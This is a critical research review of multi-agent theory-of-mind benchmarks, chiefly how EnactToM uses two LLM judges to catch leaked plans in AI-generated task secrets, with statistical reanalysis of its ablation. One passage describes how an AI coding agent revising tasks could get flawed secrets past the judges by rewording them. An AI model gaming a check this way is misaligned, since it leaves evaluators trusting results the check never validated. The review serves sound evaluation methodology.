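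An agent could avoid that mistake by following the rule "broadcast your data, wait until you have everyone else's, then compute", which would require it to track its own inbox but not to consider what anyone else knows. A high score on these problems would therefore be weak evidence that an agent models what its partners know. Because some of the problems are hard at this size, a low score is also weak evidence that it doesn't. On the easiest group of problems, a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B given all the data for the hundred-agent version answered only 20% correctly, compared with 10% for the team.

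### Rules about who may hear what

Sharing everything is no longer a good strategy when some of the information is confidential. In one example from *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a human resources agent has to plan layoffs with a manager and a finance agent without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. Agents can speak publicly or send direct messages to chosen recipients. The benchmark has 160 such scenarios, each with three to five agents.

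Another language model judges whether the agents shared what they should, asked the right colleagues for what they lacked, did so quickly and kept secrets. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean of these four measures, so a very poor result on one pulls the whole score down. GPT-5 scored 0.53 with a basic prompt and 0.62, the highest in the study, with a method called ToM-Coach. Before each turn, a separate call to the same model writes a note that lists what every other agent knows, wants and thinks about the speaker, and warns of privacy risks. The speaker reads the note before choosing what to say.

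The improvement might come from writing notes of any kind, so YS and colleagues ran a control on GPT-4o. They compared a related method, which keeps a running record of the other agents' beliefs, with a record of the same size about the agent's own plans. GPT-4o scored 0.15 with the basic prompt, 0.33 with notes about itself and 0.40 with notes about the other agents. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping notes at all, with a smaller gain from making them about the other agents. However, agents with notes about themselves were better at asking for information.

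An agent could do much of the sharing in these scenarios by following a fixed rule. Each agent's instructions list which facts it may share and which it must keep private, and labels on the facts indicate whether they can go in a public message. In the first round, an agent could go down the list and share each fact it is allowed to. This resembles a prescribed protocol, although the agent still has to choose who gets each direct message.

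The instructions list the facts an agent should share but not the questions it should ask. They name the expert on each subject, but the agent has to infer what to ask from a general objective. Asking was the weakest skill for every model, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32, compared with 0.44 to 0.78 for sharing. In about 80% of the failed cases, the agent never asked. YS and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing list of questions, which is plausible but hard to confirm because asking and sharing also differ in other ways. They could check by giving agents a list of questions or by taking away the list of facts to share.

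### Coordinating without any messages

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, in which two agents win if they choose the same word without sending each other messages. The task is named after Schelling points, choices that people converge on without communicating because they stand out. Each agent has a profession, and both see the same four words in random order. One word fits the first agent's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both more loosely and one is unrelated to either.

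For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other, and the prompt gives both of them this information.

| Condition | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | The partner is a surgeon | The partner is a tailor | Stitches |
| **Asymmetric** | The partner is a surgeon, who does not know the tailor's profession | The partner knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon does not know the partner's | Scalpel |
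| **Zero-knowledge** | Neither knows the other's profession | Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle |

The asymmetric condition mainly tests the tailor. A surgeon who always picks the word for its own profession will choose "scalpel" without considering its partner. The tailor has to realise that the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric or stitches, and give up both words.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of words, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the expected word in nearly 100% of games in both the symmetric and asymmetric conditions. The other models did much worse. Even in the symmetric condition, most of them missed the expected word in over half of the games, and they reached it in only about 20–30% of asymmetric games. A team would score 25% in the asymmetric condition if the surgeon always chose "scalpel" and the tailor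 chose at random. But tailors who chose wrongly usually picked their own word or the shared one, as if the surgeon knew who they were, so their mistakes were not random.

The researchers used three prompts. One asked only for an answer, another asked the model to think step by step, and the third told it to think about what the other player would do, given what each knew about the other. The third prompt made the clearest difference in the zero-knowledge condition, where most models reached the expected word in 10–30% of games with it. With the other prompts they almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. In other conditions, asking for explicit reasoning tended to reduce matches on the "wrong" words, but it increased expected matches only in the most capable models. Weaker models reasoned about their partners when told to, but often contradicted the prompt about who knew what.

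The third prompt tells the player to model its partner, though it does not prescribe a word. A score with this prompt measures whether a model can reason about a partner when told to. Functional theory of mind requires the model to do so unprompted, which a score without the prompt measures. The zero-knowledge results suggest that even a strong model can have one of these abilities without the other.

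A player would pass all three conditions by following a short rule: "choose the word that best fits the professions you both know, and if there are none, choose the odd one out". To apply it, the player has to know what its partner knows, but the prompt supplies this in a sentence or two. The task therefore tests whether a model can act on a description of its partner's knowledge, not whether it can discover what the partner knows. In the toy task, A has to discover some of this by looking at what B is carrying.

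Nobody gave the models the rule, so the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is still some evidence that it can choose an action to suit a partner's knowledge. Several features of the study weaken that evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, so its associations may have matched the intended ones unusually well, and a copy of it would share them. There were only ten lists, and two paired a tailor with a surgeon and used almost the same words. Most of the other models were far smaller, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the study cannot show how other leading models would do. A harder version could leave out the sentence about who knows whom and describe a meeting where only one player introduced themselves.

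## How does a secret-quality check work?

In EnactToM's secret-quality check, two language models score the private instructions in each task, and tasks with low scores go back for revision. A researcher can read a single prompt and delete any sentence that gives the answer away, but EnactToM has 300 tasks, each with separate instructions for every agent, and an AI coding agent wrote all of them, so Juneja and colleagues automated the reading.

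### What an EnactToM task contains

Each task takes place in a simulated 3D home with several rooms, furniture that opens and closes, and objects that agents can carry. Of the 300 tasks, 220 have three agents, 78 have two, and 2 have larger teams. On each turn an agent can, for example, walk to another room, open a cabinet, put down an object or send a message.

All the agents read the same description of the job, which is vague on purpose. It might tell them to "reset the house for inspection" without naming any object or place. The specifics are in the agents' secrets, the private statements that each agent receives at the start. In a task called "Inspection Staging with a Hidden Target Cabinet", a picture frame has to end up on one particular cabinet, and the agents start with these facts:

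| Agent | Where it may not go | What it knows about the frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0** | The kitchen | It belongs on cabinet 43, in the kitchen |
| **Agent 1** | The closet | It is on stool 29, in the closet |
| **Agent 2** | Neither room is off limits | Nothing |

Agent 2 can fetch the frame and carry it to the kitchen, but it doesn't know which cabinet to use. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but can't go there. Each agent can send one message. The cabinet's number has to get from agent 0 to whoever carries the frame, but none of these secrets mentions passing it on.

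Every EnactToM task keeps agents out of some rooms and limits their messages. In 172 tasks, a fixed graph also determines who may message whom, so some facts have to pass through an intermediary. Juneja and colleagues compare this to a hospital where a nurse reports to the attending physician and cannot directly contact a specialist in another department. Fewer tasks include devices whose effects the operator cannot see, like a hallway switch that controls a bedroom heater.

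The message limit is looser in the evaluation than these set-ups suggest. Agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the run the researchers use to check that a task is feasible. An agent that can send a second message has less need to choose between two facts.

Each task also has a formal goal, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for stating which facts must be true when a plan ends. Some parts of the goal are physical, such as "the frame is on cabinet 43", and others use the knowledge operator K. A run passes if all the physical parts are true at the end of the episode. The knowledge parts don't affect the pass rate. Agents answer questions based on them afterwards, such as what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open, and the answers give a separate score for literal theory of mind.

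Half of the tasks are purely cooperative. In the other half, which the researchers call mixed-motive, agents also have private side-objectives that compete with the shared goal for their turns and messages. The side-objectives are not meant to conflict directly with that goal, but in one published example the team needs a fridge open and an agent's private objective is to have it closed.

### What may go into a secret

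Secrets may contain only facts, not instructions for how to coordinate. For example, a secret can state which rooms an agent may not enter, which cabinet must end up open, or that a handle works in reverse. Juneja and colleagues introduced this rule after agents in early experiments followed coordination instructions to the letter.

The coding agent that writes the tasks sees one example of a bad secret and one of a good secret, both for agent 0.

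| | Bad secret | Good secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Wait for agent 3 to report whether stand 34 is open, then forward the answer | Agent 0 may not enter hallway 2 and has two messages, which can only go to agent 1. By the end it "must be confident a teammate knows" that stand 34 is open |
| **Whom to contact** | Named in the secret | Agent 1 is the only possibility |
| **What to say** | Whether stand 34 is open | Probably something about stand 34 |
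| **When to act** | As soon as agent 3 reports | At some point before the end |

(The bad secret actually tells agent 0 to forward the answer to agent 0, which is presumably a slip for some other agent.)

The good secret leaves agent 0 with more to work out, but it still hints at a plan. Agent 0 learns which fact matters and that a teammate needs to know it, and agent 0 can message only one teammate. If the stand is in hallway 2, agent 0 can't go and look, but it could follow a general rule such as "when you have to be sure that a teammate knows something, ask the agent you can reach", without estimating what agent 1 has seen.

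Agent 0's main remaining decision is when to ask. If it asks before anyone has opened the stand, it wastes one of its two messages. It may also have to consider whether agent 1 can see the stand, because if not, agent 1 will have to ask someone else. An agent that thinks about these things should do better than one that asks straight away, so the secret does leave some room for partner modelling.

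However, the sentence about being confident also prompts agent 0 to think about what a teammate knows, which a test of functional theory of mind should leave to the agent. This hint has a limited effect on the pass rate because agent 0's confidence is not part of the physical goal. But agent 0 does learn from the sentence that stand 34 should be open, and it can tell a teammate who is able to open it.

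A task can avoid the hint by making a partner's next action depend on the fact. In the fridge task at the start of this report, A has a reason to report that the door is open because B needs that information to bring in the tray, so A's instructions don't have to mention knowledge. The coding agent's instructions partly address the problem by requiring at least one physical action that depends on information another agent holds.

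Banning coordination instructions cannot remove every hint, because some permitted facts also narrow the agent's choice of plan. For example, "You can only message agent 1" describes the world, but it also determines whom the agent can tell. Suppose an agent can send one message to any of three teammates, about any of four facts, on any of five turns, which gives it 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 options. If it can reach only one teammate and its secrets point to one fact, it has five options, even though no sentence tells it what to do. The secret-quality check looks for sentences that do, but does not count the remaining options.

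### From a formal goal to a draft task

A person chooses only the task's category (cooperative or mixed-motive) and its epistemic depth (one to three), and the coding agent does the rest. It loads a home and looks for ideas in some existing tasks, most of which current models have failed. It then writes the formal goal, followed by the shared description and the secrets.

Juneja and colleagues settled on this order because, when the coding agent wrote the story first, it invented requirements that no program could check, such as that the agents "should feel satisfied with the arrangement", or left out things that the formal goal required. Starting from the goal also gives the writer a list of facts to distribute among the agents, but the writer can still add a sentence about how to use them.

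A program then checks that the draft's goal is valid PDDL, that every object and piece of furniture exists in the home, and that the rules for devices and messages are complete. It also counts the nested K operators in the goal and rejects the task if the count differs from the requested depth. These checks take little compute, so they run before the language models and the simulator.

### The bowl example

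The researchers also want proof that the task can be solved. Planning programs can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, but a classical planner handles only facts that are true or false and actions that change them. It cannot process a statement about what one agent knows about another's knowledge, so the researchers translate such statements into ordinary facts.

In the worked example, agent 1 is in a room with a bowl and a table, and it can send two messages to agent 0. Let φ be "the bowl is on the table". The goal has three parts:

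φ, K₀(K₁(φ)), and "cabinet 34 is open"

The translation first creates three labels that can be true or false:

- *knows-1* stands for "agent 1 knows φ".
- *knows-0* stands for "agent 0 knows φ".
- *knows-0-1* stands for "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows φ", which is K₀(K₁(φ)).

The planner treats these like any other facts and needs actions that can make them true. The translation adds an observe step for what agents can see and inform steps for what they can tell each other. It represents the message budget as two tokens, and each inform step uses one.

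| Step | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | The bowl is on the table, and agent 1 is in the room | *knows-1* becomes true |
| **Inform agent 0 of the fact** | *knows-1* is true, and a token is left | *knows-0* becomes true, and the token is gone |
| **Inform agent 0 that agent 1 knows** | *knows-1* is true, and a token is left | *knows-0-1* becomes true, and the token is gone |

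Finally, the translation replaces the original goal with four ordinary facts: the bowl is on the table, *knows-1* is true, *knows-0-1* is true and the cabinet is open. A standard planner called Fast Downward can now search for a solution. Juneja and colleagues give this one:

1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table.
2. Agent 1 observes that the bowl is there.
3. Agent 1 informs agent 0 that the bowl is on the table, using one token.
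4. Agent 1 informs agent 0 that it knows this, using the other token.
5. The other agent opens the cabinet.

The planner could leave out the third step, because *knows-0* is not part of the new goal and the fourth step does not depend on it. Real agents could combine the two messages. If agent 1 sends "the bowl is on the table", agent 0 learns where the bowl is and also that agent 1 knows it. The planner counts a separate message for each of these facts, so it may count more messages than a team would need.

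A successful search proves that the task has a solution, but the planner finds it with access to every agent's secrets, every room restriction and the whole goal. The planner's output is in effect a script. Juneja and colleagues don't let the tested agents use the planner, because the agents could then look up what each partner knows and needs to hear.

The planner also cannot detect a script in the agents' instructions. It uses the goal, the home and the message rules, but not the secrets, which are written in English and must be read to find a script. If agent 1's secrets said "put the bowl on the table, then tell agent 0", the planner would still find the same solution and approve the task.

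### The two judges

Two language models, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Kimi-K2.5 from Moonshot AI, act as judges. Each receives the full task, including the secrets and the formal goal, and scores it from 0 to 1 on eight criteria. Seven of these are secret quality, public/private grounding, agent necessity, the quality of the formal goal, mechanic utilization (whether the restrictions and devices make a difference to the task), whether the story fits the formal goal, and whether each part of the goal is relevant. The eighth is how much the agents depend on one another in a cooperative task, or how much tension the private objectives create in a mixed-motive one.

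A task needs a mean score of at least 0.65, with no criterion below 0.5, and both judges have to accept it. The judges also return a short reason for each score and a list of changes. Juneja and colleagues publish the feedback on one task, which they picked at random from their records:

| Criterion | Score | Judge's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Agent necessity | 0.7 | The agents can enter different rooms |
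| **Secret quality** | **0.3** | **Agent 0's secret prescribes how to relay information** |
| Task naturalness | 0.8 | The description is clean and general |
| Narrative consistency | 0.7 | The story matches the formal goal |
| Goal relevance | 0.8 | Every part of the goal is needed |
| Mechanic utilization | 0.4 | The room restriction is only decorative |
| Solvability | 0.9 | The goal is valid and has a solution |
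| Task interdependence | 0.6 | The agents could do some of the work in parallel |

Two of these names differ from the final list of criteria, so the feedback probably comes from another version of the prompt. The judge asked the coding agent to remove the strategy hints from agent 0's secret and to keep agent 0 out of the kitchen, where one of the target cabinets was.

The eight scores add up to 5.2, a mean of exactly 0.65, so this task met the required average even though its secret prescribed a relay. Only the rule that no criterion may fall below 0.5 excluded it, so the secret-quality check needs that rule.

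The rule still lets mediocre secrets through. A task with a secret-quality score of 0.5 passes if its other seven scores average a little over 0.67. The published, abridged instructions for the judges do not define a secret-quality score of 0.5. It could mean a secret with a mild hint, or one that the judge was unsure about.

The judges are supposed to reject a secret that prescribes a strategy, but they also look for secrets that are "actionable" and identify each object exactly. These requirements can conflict, because a writer who tries to make a secret more useful can easily go from stating that "cabinet 28 must end up open" to suggesting who should open it.

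### The all-secrets-public baseline

A task can have good secrets and a valid plan but still be impossible in the simulator, perhaps because an agent cannot reach an object. The researchers therefore run each candidate task with every secret visible to every agent, so no agent has to discover what the others know. If the agents still fail in this all-secrets-public baseline, the researchers attribute the failure to the task's physical side and reject the task. When they left this step out, 51% of the tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

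Scores on the remaining tasks are weaker evidence of theory of mind than Juneja and colleagues conclude. When the secrets are private, agents also have to use turns on messages, keep to the message graph and combine reports that arrive at different times. A team could fail at any of these despite having a good idea of what each member knows, and it could succeed just by following a fixed rule for exchanging facts.

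The baseline does not detect leaked plans either, because a secret that prescribes a relay does no harm when everyone can read it and might help the team pass.

The paper's appendix describes a stricter version of this step, which keeps a task only if the target model succeeds with public secrets and fails with private ones. This could remove some leaked plans by accident, because a model that follows the plan will often succeed even with private secrets, and the task will then be thrown out. But it also lets in some tasks by chance. If a model completes a task half the time whether or not the secrets are public, a single run of each kind will meet the condition one time in four, and the task will be kept.

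### Revising until the task passes

A failed task goes back to the coding agent, which receives the scores, the requested changes or a record of the failed run. The agent may rewrite the secrets, change the goal or start again in a different home. It can submit the task only once the judges have accepted it and the baseline has succeeded. The researchers kept roughly one task for every 13 attempts, at a cost of about $9.70 for each task in the final benchmark.

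Feedback should help the coding agent repair bad secrets. In the published example, the agent only had to delete the sentence about relaying. But if it keeps revising until the judges approve, it can also get a bad secret through by rewording it. Suppose the judges miss a certain kind of hint in 10% of readings, and the agent rewords the hint without removing it. If each reading is independent, the chance that the hint gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That chance rises with each further attempt, so the finished benchmark can contain more bad secrets than the error rate on a single reading suggests.

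### Why clean secrets are not enough

A task can have perfectly clean secrets and still require no coordination, so several of the other criteria support the secret-quality check.

The agent-necessity check rejects a task if the intended solution would still work without one of the agents. In early versions, some agents had nothing useful to do and waited for the whole episode while a teammate finished the job. Such an episode can't show whether that teammate understood its partner.

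Public/private grounding concerns the shared description. If the description of the picture-frame task said "take the frame from stool 29 to cabinet 43", agent 2 could do the job without hearing from anyone, so the information asymmetry would be gone even though the secrets were as clean as before.

The coding agent must also check its own draft by deleting every message from the intended solution. If the agents could still reach all the physical goals, the task does not test functional theory of mind. The picture-frame task passes this check because agent 2 could search the house for the frame but would have to guess which cabinet to put it on.

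Another of these self-tests covers the knowledge part of the goal. If the goal says that agent 0 must know that a cabinet is open, the coding agent checks whether agent 0 could walk in and look. The judges check this too, and require a restriction that prevents direct observation for every knowledge goal.

Deleting the messages shows whether a solution needs communication, but not whether the rule "say everything you know" would be enough. The researchers try to prevent this by asking for tasks with at least one of five patterns:

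- An agent has to choose which teammate to inform, because only one of them can act on the news.
- The right order of actions depends on what a teammate already knows.
- An agent cannot reach the person who needs a fact and has to choose a route for it.
- The right action depends on a fact that only another agent can observe.
- Private objectives affect how useful or reliable a teammate is.

The first three patterns require a decision about a particular partner. The fourth doesn't always require one, because a partner who broadcasts every observation will eventually mention the right one. A task with only the fourth pattern still meets the requirement. The judges have instructions to mark down tasks that only involve passing on a fact, which should remove some of these tasks if the judges recognise them.

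### How often does the check get it wrong?

Juneja and colleagues use both GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 as judges so that each can make up for the other's weakness. They found that GPT-5.2 rarely flagged secrets that leaked a strategy, while Kimi-K2.5 tended to accept room restrictions and other mechanics that made no difference to the task.

For secret quality, this means that most of the protection comes from Kimi-K2.5. The paper does not report how often each model misses a leaked plan, but suppose GPT-5.2 misses 80% of them and Kimi-K2.5 misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 16% of the leaks, which is hardly better than Kimi-K2.5 would do alone. If the leaks that Kimi-K2.5 misses are subtle ones that GPT-5.2 always misses too, the combined rate stays at 20%.

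The thresholds of 0.65 and 0.5 come from 50 tasks that people rated by hand. Using human ratings to choose a cut-off is reasonable, but 50 tasks is a small sample for eight criteria. If only five or ten of those tasks had prescriptive secrets, the threshold for secret quality depends on those few cases. The researchers do not report how closely the judges agreed with the human ratings or whether the thresholds worked on other tasks. The README that Juneja and colleagues published with their code gives no error rate for the judges either.

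The strictness of the screening seems to depend on which models do it. When the researchers generated tasks without the judges and scored them afterwards, between 50% and 90% failed, depending on the strength of the judging models. Stronger judges found more problems, including restrictions that had no effect and secrets that gave away too much. The failure rates cover all the criteria together, but they suggest that a better judge might still find faults in tasks that GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 accepted.

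The check removes some leaked plans, since the average pass rate rises when the researchers relax the check. But we can't tell from that rise how many leaked plans remain in the benchmark when the check is on.

Juneja and colleagues manually examined 50 randomly chosen tasks and judged 49 of them (98%) valid. This audit checked epistemic depth rather than secret quality. For each task, they asked whether the agent named in the outermost K operator was unable to enter the room where the fact held, and so had to rely on communication. The one invalid task had a goal of depth two, but both of its agents could enter the room and see the furniture themselves. In 33 of the valid tasks, information had to pass through an intermediary, while in the other 16 one direct message was enough.

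A task can pass this audit and still have a secret that prescribes the plan. Suppose an agent may not enter the hallway, and its secret reads "wait for agent 3 to tell you whether the stand is open". The agent can learn about the stand only through communication, so the depth is valid. But the secret already specifies which agent to listen to and what information to wait for.

The auditors read the agents' instructions for all 50 tasks, so they could have counted prescriptive secrets at the same time. If they had found none in a random sample of 50, the true rate could still have been as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, or around 18 of the 300 tasks.

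## What happens to scores when the check is relaxed?

When Juneja and colleagues let prescriptive secrets into EnactToM's tasks, agents passed more often, both in early development and in a later experiment. The researchers conclude that the check is essential for measuring coordination rather than obedience.

### Near-perfect scores and a 17-point rise

In the early experiments, an agent's secret might include the instruction "ask agent_1 to open the fridge and relay the result to agent_2". The agents did that, and their pass rates were near-perfect. Juneja and colleagues decided that these tasks had become tests of instruction following, because the secrets already specified whom to contact and what about.

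Juneja and colleagues later measured the effect of the check with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The average pass rate rose from 26.7% with the full pipeline to 43.5% with the check relaxed. They attribute this rise, as they did the early results, to agents following the instructions verbatim without modelling what their partners knew.

That explanation is plausible, since an agent could carry out the fridge instruction without considering agent 2. But the two percentages support only the weaker claim that the tasks from the relaxed pipeline were easier. To show that the instructions made them easier, the researchers would have to rule out other differences between the tasks. Even that would not show that partner modelling was absent, because an agent that follows an instruction may still have an accurate idea of what its partner knows.

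Transcripts would help show whether the agents were following instructions verbatim. If they were, most of the extra passes should come from tasks with an instruction in the secrets, and the agents' messages should match that instruction in recipient, content and timing. Juneja and colleagues publish transcripts only from failed runs, chosen to illustrate other problems.

The early results are harder to interpret. The paper gives no figure for them, and some early tasks needed only one agent, which makes them easy with or without a relay instruction. Juneja and colleagues also don't report how the agents did on the same early tasks with the instructions deleted.

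### Two different sets of tasks

For the ablation, the coding agent wrote one pool of tasks under the full rules and another under the relaxed ones. It did not compare the same tasks with and without a hint, so the pools could also differ in their homes, objects, goals and room restrictions.

EnactToM's main results show how much such differences can matter. The benchmark's standard and hard halves differ in one setting, the share of the coding agent's example tasks that current models had failed, which was 80% for the standard half and 90% for the hard half. Gemini-Pro passed 39.2% of its runs on the standard half and 6.7% on the hard half, and the average across all seven models fell from 18.7% to 5.2%. Changing a setting unrelated to secrets therefore moved the average by 13.5 points, almost as much as relaxing the check did.

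If Juneja and colleagues kept every other setting fixed in the ablation, as researchers normally do, a difference of this kind is unlikely to explain the rise, but they do not describe the settings. The 26.7% figure matches neither half of the benchmark, so it seems to come from a different set of tasks or models.

Besides letting plans in, relaxing the check may have had other effects. The judges use the same criterion to check that secrets identify objects exactly, so a relaxed version could admit vague secrets, which would make tasks harder. It could also admit secrets that reveal too many facts, which would make tasks easier without prescribing anything.

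The later screening could have hidden part of the effect of leaked plans. The stricter baseline step drops tasks that the target model passes with private secrets. If the researchers applied it, they removed many of the tasks in which a leaked plan worked, and the true effect is larger than 16.8 points.

### Could the gap be chance?

Juneja and colleagues do not report how many tasks or runs the two percentages are based on, which models they tested, or a margin of error. Their code README does not give these details either, and their ICML 2026 abstract does not mention the ablation. We can still calculate how large the experiment would have to be for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance.

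As an illustration, suppose each group had n runs and all the runs were independent. The two groups together would have a pass rate of 35.1%. By the usual test for comparing two proportions, a gap of 16.8 points reaches the 5% significance level when

n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.351 × 0.649 / 0.168² ≈ 62

With fewer than about 62 runs per group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. A team repeating the experiment would need about 126 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference this large.

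Runs of the same task are not independent, though, because some tasks are harder than others. The standard errors in EnactToM's main results imply 120 runs for each model on each half, or 40 tasks with three runs each. If the ablation also had 120 runs per group, how much evidence they provide would depend on how similar the three runs of a task tend to be.

| Similarity of runs of the same task | Equivalent number of independent runs per group | Probability of a gap this large by chance | 95% interval for the true gap |
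|---|---|---|---|
| No more alike than runs of different tasks | 120 | 0.6% | 5 to 29 points |
| As alike as Gemini-Pro's runs on the standard half (a correlation of about 0.3) | 75 | 3% | 2 to 32 points |
| Always the same result | 40 | 12% | −4 to 37 points |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. An experiment of that size would give fairly good evidence that the relaxed tasks were easier, but poor evidence of how much easier. These calculations also account only for chance variation, so even a very large experiment could not rule out that the two pools differed in something besides their secrets.

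### How many tasks would have to contain a plan?

Relaxing the check permits the coding agent to put plans into secrets but does not require it to. The 43.5% is therefore an average over tasks with a leaked plan and tasks without one. Let s be the share of tasks with a plan and L the pass rate on those tasks, and suppose that the other tasks still have a pass rate of 26.7%. Then

43.5 = 26.7 × (1 − s) + L × s, which gives s = 16.8 / (L − 26.7)

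If agents always passed the tasks that had a plan, as the early results might suggest, about 23% of tasks had a plan. If agents passed 60% of the tasks that had a plan, about half of all tasks had one. If every task had a plan, agents passed only 43.5% of them, which is far from near-perfect.

This is also only an illustration. If 23% of tasks contained a plan that always worked, a leaked plan would ruin any task it appeared in, and the check would matter because it keeps out that minority. If every task contained a plan and agents still failed more than half of the time, the plans were often incomplete or wrong, or the agents could not carry them out. Juneja and colleagues could decide between these possibilities by counting the tasks in the relaxed pool that contain a plan and reporting the pass rates for tasks with and without one.

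### What a leaked plan supplies

A leaked plan can help an agent in more than one way. Suppose agent 0's secrets in the picture-frame task also included the sentence "on your first turn, tell agent 2 which cabinet to use, because agent 2 can carry the frame there but doesn't know where it goes". This would give agent 0 a plan, some facts about agent 2 and a reminder that messages matter.

Any of these might be enough to make a failing team succeed. In a published run of this task, agent 0 worked on other jobs and did not send the cabinet's number until turn 16. By then agent 1 had guessed cabinet 40 and passed the guess on, and agent 2 had put the frame there. A general reminder to share useful facts early could have prevented this, even if it included no information about agent 2.

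In another run, agent 1 twice asked agent 0 to put a bowl on a kitchen counter, even though agent 0 was not allowed in the kitchen. A reminder would not have helped, because agent 1 was already communicating but was not taking into account what its partner could do.

The conclusion about partner modelling depends on which kind of help raises the score. If a reminder accounts for most of the rise, the agents may be able to model their partners but often don't think to do it. If they need facts about their partners, they have trouble inferring what a partner lacks but can choose a sensible plan once they know. If only the plan raises the score, they can't turn knowledge about a partner into a decision. Juneja and colleagues' reading combines these cases, because a leaked plan usually supplies all three kinds of help.

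### An experiment on the same tasks

A tester could separate them by taking tasks with clean secrets and adding one sentence to the secrets of the agent that holds the crucial fact. The home, the goal, the message budget and the models would stay the same. For agent 0 in the picture-frame task, the versions might be:

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| **Clean** | None |
| **Filler** | "The picture frame is made of wood." |
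| **Reminder** | "Your teammates may need facts that only you have." |
| **Partner facts** | "Agent 2 may enter the closet and the kitchen, but does not know where the frame belongs." |
| **Plan** | "On your first turn, send agent 2 the number of the cabinet." |
| **Mistimed plan** | "Once agent 2 has put the frame down, send it the number of the cabinet." |

The filler sentence shows whether adding any text changes the score. The sentence about agent 2 also works as a reminder, because it draws attention to something agent 2 doesn't know, and the plan implies that agent 2 needs the number. The informative comparisons are therefore between neighbouring rows, from the filler down to the plan. They show how much a reminder adds beyond irrelevant text, specific facts add beyond a reminder, and a finished plan adds beyond those facts.

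The mistimed plan tests the claim that agents follow instructions verbatim. An agent that does will wait until agent 2 has chosen a cabinet, probably the wrong one. An agent that considers what agent 2 needs may send the number earlier. Sending it early would be good evidence that agent 0 was not just following the instruction. Waiting would not prove that agent 0 had failed to model its partner, since it might have foreseen the problem and obeyed the instruction anyway.

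The tester should also rerun the clean version instead of relying on old results. If the tasks were chosen because a model had failed them once, the model would pass some of them on a second attempt by luck, and this would look like an effect of the added sentence.

With paired tasks, the tester can look only at those whose results differ between the two versions. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once in each version, passing 20 only with the plan and 3 only without it. The gap is 17 points, about the same as in the ablation. If the plan made no difference, each of these 23 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 2,000 experiments.

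Real results would be noisier. On the standard half of EnactToM, Gemini-Pro passed 62.5% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 12.5% all three times, so half of the tasks gave mixed results. If a pass were pure luck at the ablation's two rates, the split might be 32 to 15, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Running each version several times would reduce the noise. Even if the paired design had no statistical advantage, it would remove the doubt about whether the tasks were different.

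### When one model writes every part

An older experiment on simulated conversations came close to separating a partner's information from a central plan. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, gave pairs of characters private goals, such as buying a chair for $80 when the seller is asking $100, and generated the conversations in three ways:

| Mode | Who writes the conversation | What the writer can see |
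|---|---|---|
| **Script** | One model writes both parts | Both characters' goals and secrets |
| **Agents** | Each character has its own model | Only that character's goals and secrets |
| **Mindreaders** | Each character has its own model | Both characters' goals and secrets |

The researchers ran 450 conversations in each mode with each model, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. On average, characters scored significantly higher in both modes with full information than when they were played by separate agents with private information.

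In one cooperative task, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, have to find out whether they have a friend in common. Mindreaders did about as well as the single scriptwriter, and both did significantly better than agents that saw only their own lists. Most of the advantage here seems to come from having the partner's information, and little from having one planner. The scriptwriter also used that information early, first naming the mutual friend 13% of the way through a conversation on average, compared with 39% when separate agents had to find the friend.

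In bargaining, however, mindreaders did significantly worse than the scriptwriter, so knowing the other side's goal was not enough to match it. The scripted buyer and seller agreed on a sale in 94% of conversations, compared with 30% for separate agents. Zhou and colleagues suspect the scripted characters were too agreeable, in which case the high score does not mean they bargained well.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it as a separate agent. Its sales rate rose to 93%, but it barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one example, the trained model copied the scripts' habit of asking about particular people straight away. That habit works only for a writer who can see both lists, and the model could no longer see its partner's.

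These models are now several generations old, and the scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues also asked researchers to state how much information their simulated agents can see. They had to search the code of *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation, to find out that it originally generated social interactions in script mode. Later benchmarks such as SOTOPIA-TOM and EnactToM make the division of information an explicit part of the test.

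EnactToM's all-secrets-public baseline resembles the mindreaders mode, but it can't show how much the partner's information helps, because the benchmark includes only tasks that passed this baseline.

### Handing agents the best policy

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the agents gained information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instead gave agents a plan when the information about their partners was already public.

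The environment in Yadav and colleagues' study has ten agents and 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Messages are free and unlimited, and agents keep a copy of anything they send. They are instructed to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue. The study's ceiling is about 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which a simple program completes by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting finished tasks immediately.

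The researchers then instructed all ten agents to follow that program's strategy, which was to request what they needed from agents that had it, send what others requested, and submit each task as soon as they could. Under this prescribed protocol, the agents don't have to work out what anyone else knows, because they can see it from the directory and the requests. Every team consisted of ten copies of the same model, and the figures are averages over five runs.

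| Model | Tasks without the policy | Tasks with the policy | Share of the ceiling with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
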